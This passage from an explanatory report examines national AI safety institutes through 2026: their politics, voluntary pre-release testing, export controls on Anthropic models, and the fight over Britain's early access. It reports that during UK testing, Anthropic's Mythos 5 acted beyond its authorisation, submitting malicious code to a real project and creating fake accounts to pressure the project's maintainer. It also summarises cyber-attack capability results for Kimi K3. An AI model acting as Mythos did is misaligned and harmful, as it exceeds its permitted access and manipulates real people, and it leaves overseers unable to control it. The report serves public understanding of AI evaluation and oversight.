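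As of December 2026, the institute still has no basis in statute, and neither bill is known to have advanced beyond the June committee vote. Congress has had other AI legislation to consider. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up that bill in September, with new language on containing AI systems. Brad Carson, the advocate who had welcomed the institute's first renaming, told Gold that he expected major AI legislation within eight months, which may be optimistic because he campaigns for such laws.

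### Survival and new foundings elsewhere

An institute faces its hardest political test when opponents of the government that founded it take power. By the end of 2025 this had happened in three of the founding countries, and none had closed its institute.

Britain's Labour government inherited its institute from the Conservatives in July 2024 and kept it well funded. The institute has since become closer to the rest of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer. In September 2025 the institute appointed a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ as interim director. An interim director is therefore not in itself a sign that a government has lost interest.

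South Korea had a more turbulent transition. President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose government had co-hosted the Seoul summit and opened the institute, declared martial law in December 2024 and was removed from office the following April. Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party won the election in June 2025. The institute survived, and the law that provides for it took effect under Lee. Britain and the United States have not written their institutes into law.

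The other three institutes have had an easier time. Between the opening of their institutes and the end of 2025, Japan had two new prime ministers and Canada had one, but the same parties still led both governments. Singapore has had the same ruling party since independence. The institutes' survival suggests that support did not depend on one leader, but it does not show what an opposition party would do in power.

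More countries founded institutes after 2024. France announced one at the end of January 2025, shortly before it hosted the Paris summit. The French institute coordinates existing public bodies and is not a separate legal entity. India announced its institute the same week, with a central hub and a network of universities and other partners. Australia followed in November 2025 and committed A$29.9 million. All three governments acted without passing a dedicated law.

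Australia's decision is the most informative about backlash, because it alone came after Vance's speech in Paris and the British and American renamings.

### Why the US institute lost ground

Antipathy toward Anthropic explains the removal of Burns better than it explains the deleted announcement or the ban on publishing. The announcement concerned agreements with three of Anthropic's competitors, and the ban covered the institute's work on frontier models in general. The administration's hostility to Anthropic also seems to have faded. Trump told Axios over the summer that he no longer saw the company as a national security threat.

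Dislike of Anthropic is harder to separate from dislike of its warnings about AI. If the White House resented those warnings, it might well have objected to Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, leading the government's testers. But the best-documented dispute between the White House and Anthropic was about military use of the company's models, and the White House has not said publicly that Burns was too worried about AI risk.

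In the same months, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, set up a program to review models before release and told three agencies to measure hacking abilities. If it were hostile to concern about AI risk in general, or thought the dangers were imaginary, it would probably have reduced testing. Its actions fit better with reluctance to regulate the industry. In September Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", and the administration has not said how it will monitor their compliance.

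A contest between agencies fits more of the events, including the deleted announcement, the exclusion from meetings and the plan to move officials to the White House. Gold reported that some officials wanted the NSA to run the testing, while others argued that only the institute had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. Much of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have taken part in the contest, and people who lose a policy dispute have reason to describe it as a turf war.

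The timing also supports this explanation. The institute's worst months began more than a year after Trump took office, in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos. Agencies had little reason to compete over testing until a model appeared that could threaten national security. The American events of 2026 therefore look more like a struggle for control of testing once it had become important than a backlash against the people who first called for it.

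## Practice: access to models and influence on decisions

By May 2026 the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers took part voluntarily, and nobody had to act on the results.

### How a voluntary test works

The process starts with an agreement, such as the memoranda OpenAI and Anthropic each signed in August 2024, giving the US institute access to major new models before and after release. The government announced them in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Such memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). Both were still in force in updated form in May 2026, when three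 more developers signed up, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Before a release, the developer gives the testers access to the model, often with its safeguards weakened or removed so that they can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. The testers then give their findings to the developer, which decides whether to change anything. NIST calls any resulting changes "voluntary product improvements". The institute may publish a report or keep its findings private.

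A developer can withhold a model, hand it over too late for thorough testing, or ignore a finding, and outsiders often won't know which of these happened. A government can also get in the way, as the US government did in 2026 when it stopped its testers from publishing and asked developers not to cooperate with another government's testers.

### What the institutes have tested

The US and UK institutes first published results on the same model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the exercise as joint, though the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Anthropic had released the model on 22 October, four weeks before the results came out. The findings could have influenced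 Anthropic's decision to release the model, but early customers didn't have access to them.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also tested a version of OpenAI's o1 before its release, examining its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. Skill at software and AI development matters for loss of control because a model that is good at AI research could speed up the development of its own successors.

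Since then, the US institute's public reports on individual models have mostly covered Chinese models. Many of these are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so testers don't need the developer's permission.

The institute uses these reports largely to measure how far Chinese models trail the American frontier. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 came closer, matching an OpenAI model about six months older overall and an Anthropic model about four months older in hacking ability. The assessment also warned that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. Even a developer that took the testers' advice could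 therefore prevent only some misuse.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is the most detailed recent example of the two institutes working together. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. The institutes published preliminary results on the 23rd, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used a public benchmark of 41 tasks to test whether the model could turn known software flaws into working attacks. They also tested whether it could break into a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

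| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |
| Score on the software-flaw benchmark | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Benchmark tasks ending in the most serious kind of attack | 0 of 41 | No figure in the text | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access to the network. They noted that the simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route to the target, and that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests.

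Neither institute had the power to stop Moonshot from publishing the weights. They could give other governments and companies a few days' warning and reassure them that the model was well behind the best American ones.

### Influence on developers

The best public evidence that testing affects developers comes from the developers' own documents. Transformer reported that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list multiple vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that the US institute found. The companies probably did not have to credit anyone, but they benefit from showing that outsiders checked their models, and they may not have fixed the vulnerabilities they list.

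The US institute's absence is harder to interpret. Transformer suggests that the British testers are better at finding problems other agencies miss. The American findings may also have been classified, or the companies may have had less freedom to publish them.

Some experts suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of its Mythos model in April, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun called the reaction "drama". Governments wanted independent verification, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, and the UK institute had early access to the model. The need for such verification is perhaps the strongest argument for having an institute, because a company cannot settle doubts about its own claims.

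During the UK institute's cybersecurity evaluations in July, models took unauthorized actions against real people outside the tests. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm followed. The institute published an incident report and tightened its security. Anthropic also analyzed the model's behavior itself, so it was evidently willing to investigate a problem the institute had brought to light. But the institute's precautions had failed, which gives developers a reason to be careful about what they share with it.

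The US institute may also gain influence through federal purchasing. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of that purchasing, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI tools. A company that wants federal customers would find it harder to ignore these evaluations, though it is not clear that any purchase has yet depended on one.

The institute also works through private partners. In October Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, published the first benchmark from a partnership announced in February 2025. The benchmark has 600 questions about chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses, and Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject. The public can therefore still see some results on frontier models through a partner,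 despite the halt on the institute's own reports.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), the department was concerned that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic took both models offline, and the government later lifted the controls.

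The US institute should have had a lot of influence on this decision. The question was largely technical, the institute belonged to the same department, and it had apparently tested the model only days earlier. But its tests seem to have made little difference. Transformer attributes the outcome to a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

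That account relies partly on unnamed sources, and a private briefing might have mattered more than reporters could see. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety work. Still, Transformer found that the institute was peripheral in a similar case involving OpenAI. The administration asked the company to limit the release of its next model, and chief executive Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

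In both cases, the White House intervened out of concern about the kind of danger from advanced models that the institute exists to measure, but the institute's own advice had little influence.

### September 2026: Britain loses early access

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved partners only. It had not given the UK institute the model for pre-release testing, the first time it had left the institute out, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Comparable American organizations did have access.

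In its launch announcement, Anthropic said only that the model was available to "a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. Britain's Cabinet Office replied mildly that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The problem did not yet extend to every American developer, as Jones reported that the institute had tested OpenAI's new Astra model the week before.

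On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to those releases.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also gave the reason "Because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra, unless US agencies had already finished their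 own review. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

It is uncertain whether the White House was also behind the decision on Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that a September order prompted it. But Anthropic launched the model on 1 September, so any order probably came earlier. The government certainly helped decide who could use such models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that Anthropic needed official approval for the partners in its restricted program. The White House described the arrangement as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

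The US reversed its position in October, so developers could again give Britain early access to their models without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on the Telegraph's reporting. Butcher, also relying on the Telegraph, credited the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The White House and the companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

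*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It lasted about 40 days if we count from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

Access appears to have returned in practice. In December, the UK institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* included results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to the model the institute had missed.

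The American request is weak evidence of a backlash against testing, because the White House wanted its own agencies to test the models first. It is better evidence that governments had come to see early access as a national asset. The effect on Britain was still much the same as that of a backlash, since its institute had lost access without its own government deciding so and had no legal way to get it back.

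### The Network's guidance

The Network has worked mostly on how to test models and much less on what governments should do with the results. Its 2024 pilot was only a practice exercise, and NIST acknowledged that at least two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy for leading models.

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions, summarized in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The agreed points are sensible but basic. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for, explain their methods so others can repeat the work, and report how uncertain their results are.

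One open question was whether evaluators should use "risk models", explanations of how what a test measures could lead to real-world harm. The members said they left this open because some tests, such as those on public benchmarks, are not meant to measure risk. Leaving it open seems odd for a group founded to understand AI's risks.

The Network next completed guidance for outside evaluators, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes its advice on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting the best performance out of a model. The guidance builds on an earlier NIST publication, so American work still influenced the Network after Britain took over as coordinator.

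The Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes each wrote a paper on one of February's open questions. The French institute advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first what decision a test would inform, and what results would change it. By that standard, the Network has little to show so far, since neither of its 2026 summaries names a government or company that changed a decision because of its work. This may be too harsh a test for technical guidance, which usually takes effect slowly, as people adopt it.

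Individual members have had more visible effects on one another. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software. The Kimi K3 assessment also came from two members working together directly.

### How outsiders judge the institutes

In an opinion article, Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the UK institute "highly effective", citing its software, its success in recruiting technical staff on government salaries, and the dozens of vulnerabilities it has found through pre-deployment testing. The vulnerability figure comes from the annual report of the department that runs the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also write that ten other countries set up similar bodies, partly in recognition of the institute's success. But their source is a British release on the Seoul agreement of May 2024, and several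 of the countries that signed had no institute at the time.

Transformer also rates the British institute well above the American one, based on interviews and the developers' documents. It found that the UK institute contributes to regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, though the article names no rule that resulted. However, it credits the US institute with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington and says the institute was expected to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was then developing.

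Neither assessment can isolate what the testing changed. The best method would be to compare the version of a model the testers received with the one the developer released, and check which findings led to the differences. Only the developers and the institutes have the information to do that.

Independence from the industry is also hard to judge from outside. Khlaaf's worry about partnerships with developers applies to staff as well, since Paul Christiano, the US institute's head of AI safety, once led alignment research at OpenAI. An institute that refused to hire from the companies would have fewer conflicts of interest, but probably also fewer people able to find problems in a frontier model.

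Critics disagree about what to do next. Transformer argues that writing the US institute into law would give it some protection from political interference, and that more money alone would not give it authority. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain's institute would need legislation to compel access to models. They recommend that it also help build a domestic industry of private AI evaluators and do more research on problems such as tracing the actions of AI agents. That would make it less vulnerable to another American refusal. But most of its known influence on developers has come from testing their models before release, so it would have to take care not to neglect that work.
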